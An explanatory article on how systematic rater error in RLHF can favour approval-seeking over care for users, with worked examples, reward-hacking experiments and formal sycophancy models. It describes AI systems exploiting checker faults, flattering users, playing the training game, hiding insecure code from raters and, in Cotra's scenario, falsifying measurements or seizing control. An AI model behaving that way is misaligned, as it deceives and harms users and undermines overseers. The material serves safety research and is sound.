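# Systematic rater error and the difference between seeking approval and caring about users in AI training

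## How feedback training works and the two policies compared

Systematic rater error is a mistake that raters, the people or programs that score an AI model's answers, make regularly enough for the model to predict. Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on these scores. Training strengthens whatever produced high-scoring answers, including wrong answers that raters predictably score highly. A model that sought the raters' approval and a model that sought the user's good would behave alike wherever the raters judge well. Where the raters make regular mistakes, the two models could act differently, and the one seeking approval would then score higher.

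### The training procedure

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned to continue text by predicting the next word across a vast amount of writing. Such a model contains a lot of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B received the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with a jumble of executive orders and calendar facts.

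OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for turning such a model into an assistant. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors as raters. The raters first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The raters then ranked four to nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a number instead of text.

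The fitting rests on a simple assumption about choice. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score that the reward model gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. A rater then prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and fitting means adjusting the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The difference between two scores is the log odds of the preference. If nine raters in ten prefer one answer, its score should stand ln 9, or about 2.2, above the other's.

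In the last step no human scores anything. The model answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it maximises is the average of

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, meaning the model seen as a rule for choosing what to say, and $\pi_0$ is the model before this step. The second term, known as a KL penalty, discourages large departures from $\pi_0$. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy's reward-model score rises but the policy doesn't get better. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT also did better on a measure that didn't depend on preference, giving truthful and informative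 answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that people often answer falsely.

### Who does the scoring in 2026

RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert describes a sequence of imitation, preference training (the stage that includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code with tests. In preference training, AI models have taken over much of the scoring from human raters, partly because they cost less. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI model's costs less than a cent.

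Some of these AI raters work from written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model reads two answers along with a principle and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Since late 2024, developers have also increasingly used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for one particular prompt. An AI judge marks each answer against these criteria. Developers still use human comparisons, and Lambert reports that companies often regard them as a substantial technical advantage.

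He also offers the rule of thumb that human preference data are high in noise and low in bias, while AI-generated preference data are the reverse. If that holds, switching to AI raters replaces scattered mistakes with systematic ones. But the rule is a practitioner's impression, not a measurement, and "low in bias" only means lower than in AI-generated data, so human raters may still make systematic mistakes.

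### What is wanted, what raters score and what training uses

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The oracle reward, $R^{\ast}$, represents what the developers truly want, such as a correct answer. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the score that an individual rater gives in practice, often in a hurry. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, comes from a cheap automatic substitute for the rater, normally a reward model, and is the only one of the three that the training algorithm receives. In the paper's programming task, the oracle reward required a program to pass every test for the problem, the human reward was the verdict of a student who had ten minutes to judge the program, and the training reward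 required the program to pass only the two simplest tests.

Overloaded raters take shortcuts and miss subtle faults, and they approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors mostly judged answers to prompts that other people had written, so they had to guess what the user had meant. The team also asked them at first whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about what people would later do with the text.

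The policy also depends on how well the reward model fits the raters' preferences. A poor fit can lead the policy towards answers that no rater would like, but a good fit does not correct the raters' own errors. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) argue in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a reward learned from preferences reflects the population that supplied them, so any systematic bias in the reward comes from their feedback. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fitted reward models to four groups of contractors and tested them on a fifth. The models predicted 69.6 per cent of the new group's choices, against 72.4 per cent for contractors in the training groups. Most of what the reward models learned was therefore common to the raters, but the test cannot separate shared good judgement from shared mistakes.

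### The approval-seeking policy and the caring policy

An approval-seeking policy picks, in each situation, the answer it expects the rater to score highest, so it maximises the expected value of $R^{\text{human}}(x,y)$. A caring policy picks the answer it expects to be best for the user, whatever the score. This is the same as maximising the expected value of the oracle reward $R^{\ast}(x,y)$ if that reward measures how good the answer is for the user. To do so, it must measure more than correctness, since a correct answer can still be useless to the person who asked.

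Both definitions describe choices and deliberately leave out what goes on inside the model, because scores can't measure it. If the raters judge correctly in every training situation, the two policies give the same answers and earn the same scores, so the reward doesn't strengthen one over the other. Cotra makes this point about the most favourable case in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Even if developers removed every situation in which dishonesty is rewarded, honesty would only tie with what she calls playing the training game (making one's behaviour look as good as possible to the trainers, and knowingly setting aside their intent where that scores higher). The scores would therefore not determine which of the two a model develops.

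Observing the finished model doesn't settle the matter either. Ouyang and colleagues measured whether the model's statements were true, not whether they were honest, because measuring honesty would have meant comparing the statements with the model's beliefs, which they had no way to infer. A false answer that pleases the rater earns the same reward whatever produced it, and there are several possible explanations. The model may have predicted the rater's mistake and catered to it. It may have absorbed the misconception, from the scores or from the text it first learned from, and be giving the best answer it has. Or training may have left it with a habit of agreeing that doesn't involve predicting anyone's reaction.

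### A thousand questions

A small calculation shows when the scores do separate the two policies. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each with one true answer and one tempting false answer, and the true answer is always better for the user. Raters approve whichever answer they believe. They believe the true answer on 900 questions and all believe the false one on the other 100.

A policy that always gives the true answer earns 900 approvals. A policy that predicts what the raters will approve earns 1,000, because it gives the true answer on the 900 questions the raters get right and repeats their misconception on the other 100. The reward gap, meaning the extra reward for pleasing the raters over being correct, is 100 approvals, all on the questions the raters get wrong.

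If the raters instead know every correct answer, but a faulty form flips 100 of their 1,000 scores at random, the error rate is still one in ten. Truth-telling still receives about 900 approvals. The policy that repeats the 100 falsehoods does worse than before, because a false answer is now approved only if its score is flipped. It gets about 810 approvals for its true answers and 10 for its false ones, or 820 in all. No other policy can beat 900 on average, because nothing in a question or an answer predicts which scores will be flipped.

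Let $p$ be the probability, given everything the policy can see, that the rater will approve the false answer and reject the true one. The expected reward is $p$ for the false answer and $1-p$ for the true one, so the false answer gets more reward only when $p$ is above one half. Random flips make $p$ 0.1 on every question, while the shared misconception makes it 1 on 100 questions and 0 on the other 900. The average is 0.1 in both cases, so a developer who knew only the overall error rate could not tell the harmless random flips from the troublesome misconception.

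Whether a false answer wins more approval depends largely on what information the policy has. Suppose that only half of the raters hold the misconception on those 100 questions. If the policy can't tell which raters hold it, $p$ is one half and the false answer gains nothing. But if the raters are the users themselves and mention their opinion when they ask, the policy can agree with the believers and tell everyone else the truth. It then gets 1,000 approvals, against 950 for always telling the truth. This is sycophancy, which means affirming a user's belief because it is the user's, against accuracy or sound judgement. It can increase approval even when the raters as a group have no error in common.

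Random and shared errors still have different effects when a reward model sits between the rater and the policy. If the errors are random flips, a reward model trained on enough comparisons scores the true answer about 2.2 higher than the false one on every question. The flips shrink this lead but don't reverse it. If the raters share a misconception, the reward model scores the false answer higher on the 100 questions the misconception affects, and more comparisons from the same raters only strengthen that preference.

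### Random and systematic error in training runs

Experiments support the distinction between random and systematic error, at least for automatic checkers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. A systematic error also depends on the question or on other features of the answer, and a model can learn to trigger or avoid it. The researchers trained two small open models on chains of decimal addition and subtraction, using a checker whose faults they controlled.

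Moderate random errors in the checker delayed learning but made little difference to final accuracy. In the next experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word, right or wrong. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of their answers and still reasoned mostly correctly, but their accuracy stalled below the level that a sound checker produces. When the word was "python", the models began writing code with an invented output, and accuracy fell nearly to zero. Wrongly rejecting correct answers did much less damage. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the arithmetic, though later than usual.

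These runs also show that a reward gap doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to exploit it. Training can strengthen only behavior the model already produces. Common algorithms score each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. Suppose the model answers one of the 100 misconception questions four times, and the three true answers earn a reward of 0 while the one false answer earns 1. The average is 0.25. The false answer is 0.75 above it and becomes more likely, while the true answers are 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all four had been true, each would have matched the average, and the model would have had no difference to learn from. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar with trigger phrases that accompanied wrong answers. Phrases that were common at the start ruined training, while rare ones tended to disappear.

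The researchers planted these faults in a task with a known right answer. Human raters are less uniform than a checker that looks for a word, which could weaken the effect. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that a trigger that worked only half the time was not exploited in the same tests.

In the survey, the harm from an error depended less on its frequency than on whether the policy could find and reproduce it. Random errors give a policy no reason to cater to raters, but the survey shows that they can still produce a worse assistant. It measures the remaining training signal as $J = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$, where $\rho^{+}$ is the rate at which a checker accepts wrong answers and $\rho^{-}$ the rate at which it rejects right ones. When $J$ is zero, the policy can learn nothing from the rewards. In the thousand-question example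 with random flips, $J$ is 0.8, which is also the average reward a policy loses for each falsehood. Under a fixed training budget or a KL penalty, random errors also lower the final accuracy, though the effect varies widely between models. One Qwen model lost under four percentage points with the rewards flipped on 40 per cent of questions, while a Llama model collapsed at 30 per cent.

The survey's figures for AI raters fit Lambert's rule of thumb. On one set of mathematics problems, an AI judge approved 33.6 per cent of wrong answers. A rule-based checker approved none of them, though it rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers. In a training run with a judge that tended to approve stock openings, 94 per cent of the model's outputs turned into the phrase "Thought Process:". Using several AI judges adds less protection than the same number of independent judges would, because their errors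 overlap. Nine leading AI judges made such similar mistakes that Gupta and Joshi count them as about two independent votes.

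## The argument that predictable rater mistakes reward playing the training game

In the thousand-question example, a policy that always tells the truth earns 100 fewer approvals than one that predicts the raters' judgments. Several AI safety researchers argue that a capable model trained on such scores would learn the 100 wrong answers and also a general strategy of giving raters whatever they will approve. These researchers had in mind systems much more capable than the assistants of their day, and they disagree about some steps of the argument.

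### Predicting ratings means predicting their errors

Item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, is a short version of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote the list, starts from the claim that human raters make regular errors that can be described briefly. A program that learned to predict ratings perfectly would have to learn these errors too, and it would predict high scores for the answers that mislead people.

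Suppose raters give long answers an extra point regardless of content. A program that predicts scores from quality alone will regularly underestimate the scores of long answers. Adding one rule, "a point more for length", corrects the predictions, and further ratings confirm the rule. A better learning method would only find it sooner, which is why Yudkowsky calls the problem a fact about the environment and not about the optimiser. These errors are also easy to learn because one short rule describes them all, whereas a program would have to memorise a thousand unrelated errors one at a time.

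He adds, in the next item, that the world corrects false beliefs but doesn't correct goals in the same way. A model with a false belief makes predictions that fail, and training removes the belief. A goal that fits all the training cases but goes wrong elsewhere produces no failures during training. Similarly, a model that repeats the raters' misconceptions gets no signal that it is wrong, because the raters approve.

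In item 20, Yudkowsky also claims that an AI which perfectly learned and perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people giving them. This means that raters' approval would be a dangerous goal for a very powerful system. He doesn't claim there that a model trained on approval would acquire that goal, and elsewhere in the list he argues that training on a score doesn't reliably make a system pursue that score. His example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, although humans don't explicitly pursue that goal.

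### Cases where honesty scores lower

Cotra addresses that missing step in her 2022 essay. She imagines a company, Magma, training a model, Alex, on a wide range of tasks, largely with human judgements as the reward, until Alex can do scientific research on its own. By then Alex understands how its training works and who scores it. Cotra compares it to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. She assumes that Magma takes only basic precautions, and says she does this to get a clear starting point, not because she believes companies will behave that way.

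Cotra looks for cases in this setting where honest or harmless behaviour would score lower. The clearest are those where raters hold false beliefs and Alex knows better. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored higher by hiding anything it had worked out about the solar system or natural selection. Cotra would be very surprised if there were no truths that modern engineers similarly mistake for dangerous or immoral lies.

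Alex could also earn higher ratings by seeming kinder, more hard-working or closer to the raters' politics than it is, much as a barista can earn bigger tips by being charming. And people regularly underestimate some kinds of harm. Cotra mentions quick fixes that cause harm later (such as diet pills and subprime loans), rare disasters (such as the 2008 financial crisis and pandemics) and harms spread thinly over many people (such as air pollution). If Alex ran Magma's supply chain, it could improve the daily efficiency that everyone notices while leaving the company more exposed to a rare, very expensive shortage.

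The examples don't all require the same abilities. To hide heliocentrism from the Church, Alex must know more than its raters and know what they believe. A model could learn a charming manner without either, by trial and error from higher scores. All the examples come from human affairs, and none measures how often people scoring AI answers make such mistakes. Raters paid to check answers may be more alert than customers leaving tips.

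Honesty could score as well as playing the training game only if developers removed every case where predictable rater mistakes reward playing the game. If a few remain, Cotra argues, the best-scoring strategy is to behave well everywhere else and keep looking for more of them. She thinks better raters and additional tests would change which rater mistakes a model could benefit from, but wouldn't remove the incentive to exploit them.

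When Cotra says training "incentivizes" playing the training game, she means only that this strategy earns more reward than the alternatives. She also thinks training would find it, but that is a separate claim. A common objection is that reward strengthens whatever computation produced an answer, so a model could become very good at earning reward without having it as a goal. This objection doesn't refute her claim about incentives, which concerns what the model does, but it does weaken any inference from approval-winning behaviour to a desire for approval.

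The same gap between behaviour and motive applies to caring about users. Cotra considers an Alex that comes to want to help people early in training. Acting on this openly would lose Alex reward whenever the raters were wrong, so training would push it to give up the goal or stop acting on it. If Alex still had the goal at the end, it had probably kept it by behaving exactly as if it were maximising reward, so its record would look the same as that of a model with a quite different aim. Rater errors therefore discourage caring behaviour directly, but a caring motive only indirectly. Cotra grants that a drive to help may be more likely to develop than a random goal, because it would have earned reward early on. Many other drives would have too, such as a drive to understand things or to finish tasks quickly.

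### Happy people or ratings that indicate happy people

Eli Tyre and John Wentworth discuss item 20 in a written dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. He expects it to lose some value where it is wrong and do well elsewhere.

Tyre's own first thought is that feedback filters a model's misleading answers. Raters mark down the misrepresentations they catch and reward those they miss, so over time the surviving ones become harder to detect. Tyre connects this with *What Failure Looks Like* by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, which describes a world where all the measurements look excellent but the reality behind them is hollow. He wonders whether raters could avoid the problem by scoring a fixed set of described outcomes instead of the model's own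 answers, but then realizes that a model trained on the resulting reward model would exploit the reward model instead.

Wentworth treats this filter as a separate problem. He explains item 20 using two concepts that a capable AI would have, one of human happiness and one of the process that produces ratings. The AI can use both to make predictions, but its planning might aim at only one. When both aims lead to the same action, they earn the same reward. Whenever they lead to different actions in training, aiming at high ratings earns more than aiming at human happiness, because training rewards ratings. Wentworth cautions that his picture of an AI planning towards one of its concepts may not describe real AI systems well.

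Wentworth also disputes that the ratings are only slightly off, saying that in many situations they are very far from what people want. At a theme park, for example, queues take up 95 per cent of his visit but only about 30 per cent of his memory of it, so a rating given afterwards would be too high. He also recalls that people badly underestimate how much a long commute will affect their happiness. He gives some of these examples from memory, and they concern people's judgements of their own lives, not of an AI model's answers. They make systematic error plausible but don't show how large it is in training.

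Tyre then asks whether omniscient raters would solve the problem. Wentworth answers that they would remove the pressure towards seeking ratings but leave the outcome undetermined. If happy people and ratings indicating happy people always coincide in training, the AI could end up wanting either, and the two goals could lead to different behaviour later. The outcome would then depend on other influences, such as a tendency of training to find simpler solutions. Cotra suspects that the AI would still be more likely to play the training game in this case, but she doesn't defend that view in the essay.

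Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Even perfect feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee that training produces an honest agent rather than one that simulates the evaluator. Correct ratings leave both outcomes possible, so the result does not predict dishonesty. Regularly mistaken ratings, however, count against the honest agent.

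### A hidden harm and a delayed consequence

When raters miss a harm, training may either ignore it or favour it. Suppose a shop owner asks an assistant for a login page. The assistant can write a secure page or one with a hole that lets strangers read customer records. A working page is worth 5 points to the owner, and the hole subtracts 10 points on average. The insecure page may also be more convenient, for instance because it skips a confirmation email, and that convenience is worth 1 point.

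| Situation | Rater's score for the secure page | Rater's score for the insecure page | Worth of the secure page to the owner | Worth of the insecure page to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater finds the hole, and the pages are otherwise alike | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| The rater misses the hole, and the pages are otherwise alike | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| The rater misses the hole, and the insecure page is more convenient | 5 | 6 | 5 | −4 |

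If the rater finds the hole, the approval-seeking policy and the caring policy both write the secure page. If the rater misses it and the pages otherwise look alike, the scores are equal and this request puts no pressure on the model. What it writes then depends on habits learned elsewhere, which could be good, since raters who catch holes in other programs may teach it to write secure code in general. If the rater misses the hole and the insecure page is also more convenient, training works against caring about the owner, because the insecure page gains a point of approval but leaves the owner 9 points worse off.

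Exact ties are probably uncommon, because precautions usually have some visible drawback, such as an extra step or a longer answer. So even if a harm earns no reward by itself, leaving out the precaution against it can earn a small one.

Raters can reverse the pressure without catching every hole. If they find a hole with probability $q$ and then deduct the full 10 points, the more convenient insecure page earns $6-10q$ on average, against 5 for the secure one, so it does better only when $q$ is below one tenth. A policy that could tell when a hole would escape notice could still gain by writing insecure pages only in those cases. In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra expects a capable model to pick up cues about who is likely to be scoring it and what that person knows.

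Training would make the insecure page more common even if the model didn't know about the hole. In that case, a caring policy might write the same page, since it also acts on what it expects. Wentworth mentions a related possibility, that training could select against an AI thinking about those effects of its plans that people would dislike. Such a model would do hidden harm without concealing anything it had noticed.

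When an answer's consequences are delayed, the answer itself may contain no error for a rater to find. Suppose someone asks for a way to lose weight, and the assistant can suggest a crash diet or a slow change in eating habits. The person scores the crash diet 8 and the slow plan 6 that afternoon. A year later, after regaining the weight, they would give the crash diet 3 and the slow plan 7. Training uses the first scores, so it favors the crash diet by two points, although the slow plan turns out better by four.

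The rater's mistake here is in forecasting. A dietitian who expected the weight to return could mark the crash diet down without waiting a year to see the result, and the reward gap would shrink or reverse. If nobody, including the model, could have foreseen the result, a caring policy would have no reason to avoid the crash diet either. The two policies behave differently when the model can foresee something that raters regularly overlook. Yudkowsky expects this to become normal with very capable systems, because their output would act through a large and partly unknown world, and people could not tell by inspecting it whether its effects would be good.

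### Whether simple lessons come first

Tyre objects that the order of learning may matter. Early in training, a model has no detailed picture of the people scoring it. He suggests that a lesson such as "don't hurt people" is easier to learn than a theory of how raters behave, so the lesson may already influence the model by the time the model can predict its raters. Similarly, children learn not to steal at an age when they are easily caught, and most still don't steal as adults when they could get away with it.

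For this to protect users, the model has to generalise its lessons far enough but not too far. In Tyre's example, a model penalised for stabbing someone with a pine-handled knife must not conclude that a birch-handled one is acceptable. It has to learn something broader, such as respect for people's bodies. But if it generalises so far that it learns only to avoid whatever the training process penalises, it will hurt people whenever that process would approve. Similarly, an assistant that loses points for inventing a scientific study should learn not to invent studies at all, rather than to invent only those that raters won't look up.

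Wentworth replies that a penalty can teach an AI either to avoid hurting people or to seek good ratings. He imagines a simulated test in which the AI could lock its raters into suits that only let them give a thumbs-up. An AI that aims at ratings refuses, because the real raters outside the simulation would score it badly, and training reinforces that reasoning. Outside the simulation, the same reasoning would lead the AI to lock up the real raters. The AI doesn't need to deceive anyone or plan beyond the current task for this to happen. Its refusal in the test looks the same as that of an AI that had learned not to hurt people.

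Wentworth also replies that simple urges will matter less in more capable systems. Humans act on a mixture of instincts and general planning. He expects an AI's motives to depend less on instincts, because its training would probably continue for some time after it became capable of improving itself. But he allows that an AI could keep a human-like mixture if it becomes powerful only after training, for example because people find better ways to prompt it.

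Tyre is not fully persuaded. He suggests that an AI that already cared about people might go along with the raters' errors during training so that training would not change that motive. He calls this scenario bizarre, though it closely resembles Cotra's helpful model that behaves as if it wanted reward. By the end, he tentatively accepts the argument as a good guess about superintelligent systems, while allowing that they may turn out differently.

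The exchange depends on what happens to early lessons when later training rewards exceptions to them, which neither side tests. Pretraining text exposes assistants to ideas of honesty and harm before any rater scores their answers. But it doesn't clearly favor caring about users over seeking approval, because it also contains plenty about flattery and what people like to hear.

Wentworth also sketches a hopeful view that he attributes to Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher. In this view, a model might form roughly the concept of happiness that people intend, and training might happen to make it act on that concept instead of pursuing ratings. Item 20 is compatible with this, since it describes only what would follow if a model maximised ratings. A reader commenting on the dialogue finds Turner's arguments convincing for training like ChatGPT's but not for much stronger systems. If that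 reader is right, the two sides disagree partly because they have different systems in mind.

### Small gaps and local habits

Tyre also points out that raters reward much truly good behaviour, some of which should shape what the model cares about. In the thousand-question example, approvals for true answers can't give the truthful policy an advantage over the policy that predicts the raters, because both receive them. But a model that started out truthful would lose reward on only one question in ten.

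Such a model might change only its answers to those questions. A policy that tells the truth except on a memorised list of the 100 misconceptions earns 1,000 approvals, exactly as many as the policy that predicts the raters, so the scores don't favour a general strategy over memorised exceptions. The two policies differ only when someone asks about a misconception that isn't on the list, in which case the first tells the truth and the second repeats the falsehood.

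Tyre guesses that GPT-4, released in 2023, is much more like a collection of overlapping rules of thumb than a system that searches for plans. The planted-word experiments by Egashira and colleagues are also consistent with models learning simple habits. A model can learn to open its answers with "Certainly" because that word earns reward, without representing the checker that gives the reward.

The reply in Cotra's *Appendices* depends on how varied the training is. A model trained on a narrow range of situations loses little by following simple rules that worked before, but when training covers a very wide range with many unusual cases, memorised rules stop working and the model does better by working out what would earn reward in each case. Suppose every round of training brings 1,000 new questions, 100 of them involving misconceptions the model hasn't met as questions before. The list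 policy then earns about 900 approvals per round, while a policy that can predict the raters still earns 1,000.

A model could learn something between a list and a full model of the rater. If raters' errors are as easy to describe as Yudkowsky believes, a few broad habits may earn most of the available reward. One such habit is agreeing with whatever opinion the user has stated, which works even on questions the model has never seen. A model with that habit would be sycophantic in many new situations without predicting anyone's reaction. The more simply a rater's errors can be described, the less a model needs general reasoning about raters to exploit them. Simple errors therefore make bad behaviour more likely to spread, but they weaken the case that it comes from a general aim of winning approval.

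Some people have told Cotra that honesty may be an especially simple or natural strategy, which training might favour even if it earns somewhat less reward. She considers this a dangerous bet because it assumes that the training method is powerful enough to produce a world-changing model but too weak to find a strategy that predictably earns more reward.

In the *Appendices*, Cotra describes evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would take a model that can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it would approach purple ones instead. If they could repeatedly make such predictions in different areas, they would show that they understood how training departs from the strategy that earns the most reward. But her test fits a case where only one ability earns the reward. In the thousand-question example, a list of habits and a model of the raters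 can earn the same reward, so a model with the list gives up no reward. Cotra also wrote in 2022 that she could learn little from experiments on the models of the time, because they lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play the training game.

The gap is also small only on average, because all of it falls on questions where the raters share a misconception. Wentworth makes the same distinction, saying that a rough approximation of what people want would be fine if it were roughly right everywhere. The danger lies in areas where the score doesn't match what people want at all, especially if a powerful system can seek those areas out. Tyre replies that less extreme errors also cause trouble. At twenty he measured his reading by pages per day and drifted towards lighter books that were quicker to read, although nothing about his situation was unusual.

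### Pleasing raters and taking control

Cotra concedes that manipulating raters in the laboratory would not in itself be catastrophic. People also tell white lies, slant answers to suit someone's politics and put extra effort into whatever is easiest to measure. Students do this to teachers, and advertisers and politicians do it to the public. Such behavior causes harm, but most people don't regard it as an imminent danger.

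Cotra argues that the strategy could lead to catastrophe once many copies of Alex were working in the outside world. People would then understand less of what the copies did and would score them on rough impressions, such as whether profits were rising. She argues that a system that maximised reward could eventually do best by falsifying what people see, coercing them or taking over the computers that record the scores. Developers who punished failed attempts could end up teaching it to wait for a better chance.

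Rater error alone doesn't establish this conclusion. The system also has to plan over long periods, people have to lose track of its actions, and an attempt to take control has to be likely to succeed. Cotra's case doesn't depend entirely on approval-seeking, either. She also expects an Alex with no interest in reward to attempt a takeover, because most other aims would be easier to pursue without human control.

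Tyre doubts the step from pleasing raters to such extreme plans. Since training rewards both what is good and what merely looks good, he expects some concern for the good to survive and to count against seizing control. One of the dialogue's commenters also reports theorems, proved with Drake Thomas, showing that even extremely hard selection for a flawed score can produce great real value if extremes of value are more common than extremes of error. Another commenter replies that the theorems' assumptions fail in many typical cases, because errors in a score are often not independent of the value it is meant to measure.

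The harm to users doesn't depend on how that dispute turns out. A security flaw in a shop's login page harms the owner just as much even if the model that wrote the page never seeks power.

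## Formal models of biased and incomplete feedback

A reward gap shows which answers training favours, but not how often the trained model will give them. Several groups have built mathematical models of feedback training that predict how often it will. These models heavily simplify raters and training, which makes it possible to derive exact conditions under which rater mistakes make a policy worse.

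### How training multiplies agreement

Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which a user expresses a false belief. Before RLHF, the model sometimes agrees with the user and sometimes corrects them. Because of the KL penalty, training does not simply switch to whichever answer scores highest. Under ideal training, the probability of each answer grows or shrinks according to its score:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}.$$

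The divisor $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the original model's answers, and it makes the new probabilities add up to one. $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high-scoring answers. It is the reciprocal of the weight on the KL penalty in InstructGPT's objective, so a larger $\beta$ here means a weaker penalty. InstructGPT uses $\beta$ for the weight itself.

Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time, and agreeing answers score 1 while corrections score 0. At $\beta=1$, the weight of each agreeing answer is multiplied by $e$, or about 2.72, and the weight of each correction stays the same. The agreeing answers then have a total weight of 0.54 against 0.8 for the corrections, so the trained model agrees about 40 per cent of the time. At $\beta=3$, the factor is about 20, and agreement rises to about 83 per cent.

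A model that starts at 1 per cent changes much less, reaching only about 2.7 per cent at $\beta=1$ and 17 per cent at $\beta=3$. But a low starting rate doesn't keep agreement low as $\beta$ grows, and at $\beta=5$ the model agrees 60 per cent of the time.

Real answers have many different scores. For the general case, let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The change in the rate of agreement is then

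$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(A,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z},$$

where the covariance is taken over the original model's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers have a larger factor on average than corrections, and sycophancy rises in exactly those cases. In the example, the covariance is $0.2\times0.8\times(e-1)$, or 0.27. Dividing by $Z$, which is 1.34, gives the rise of 20 percentage points.

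When $\beta$ is small, the average scores of the two kinds of answer determine whether training increases agreement. At larger values, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case where this reverses the outcome. Suppose agreeing answers all score 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually clear, scores 2. Corrections average only 0.2, so training at $\beta=1$ increases agreement from 20 to 29 per cent. At $\beta=3$, the clear corrections outweigh the other answers, and agreement falls to 11 per cent. The reverse can also happen, where a few very flattering answers increase agreement even though corrections score higher on average.

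Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating $N$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, known as best-of-$N$, depends only on the order of the scores. If agreement always outscores correction, the method selects an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the $N$ answers agrees. A model that agrees 20 per cent of the time would then deliver agreement 59 per cent of the time with four answers and 97 per cent with sixteen, even if agreement scored only a hundredth of a point higher.

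### From raters' choices to the reward gap

Optimisation amplifies an existing reward gap. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to raters' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. They measure rater bias as the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over all such pairs. If the raters' choices fit the formula that the reward model assumes, this average equals the average reward gap. In that case, a gap of one point means that raters choose the agreeing answer in about 73 per cent of comparisons.

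| How often raters prefer agreement | Reward gap | Agreement before training | Agreement at $\beta=1$ | Agreement at $\beta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 20% | 40% | 83% |
| 73% | 1.0 | 1% | 2.7% | 17% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 20% | 23% | 31% |

A slight bias does little damage under weak optimisation but can do a lot under strong optimisation. With raters who prefer agreement only 55 per cent of the time, the model that starts out agreeing 20 per cent of the time ends up agreeing 65 per cent of the time at $\beta=10$.

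Counting how often agreement wins can be misleading, however. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54 per cent of all comparisons, but the reward model gives corrections the higher average score. To fit the crude answer's 1 per cent win rate, the model has to score it very low, which pulls down the average for agreement.

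Raters' choices may also fit no set of scores, for example if they prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. The bias then reliably predicts the direction of the reward gap only if it is large compared with the reward model's errors in reproducing the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers in which the raters lean towards agreement but the fitted rewards lean slightly towards correction.

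The bias in this model favours whatever opinion the user holds. Raters could reward agreement with users on both sides of an argument, so a developer would not remove the bias by balancing the training data between the two sides.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief, and annotation studies give this explanation some support. Raters might also share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared misconceptions matter much, training will produce more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and scores the answers, as when users rate their own conversations. They don't test this conjecture, though it is plausible.

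### The smallest penalty that prevents the rise

Shapira and colleagues also work out how much to subtract from the score of each agreeing answer so that training doesn't increase agreement. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among the original model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average among its corrections. The required penalty is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

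In the first example, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{\beta}$, so the penalty is 1 for every $\beta$, which cancels the reward gap and restores the original agreement rate of 20 per cent. If corrections already have the larger average factor, the penalty is zero.

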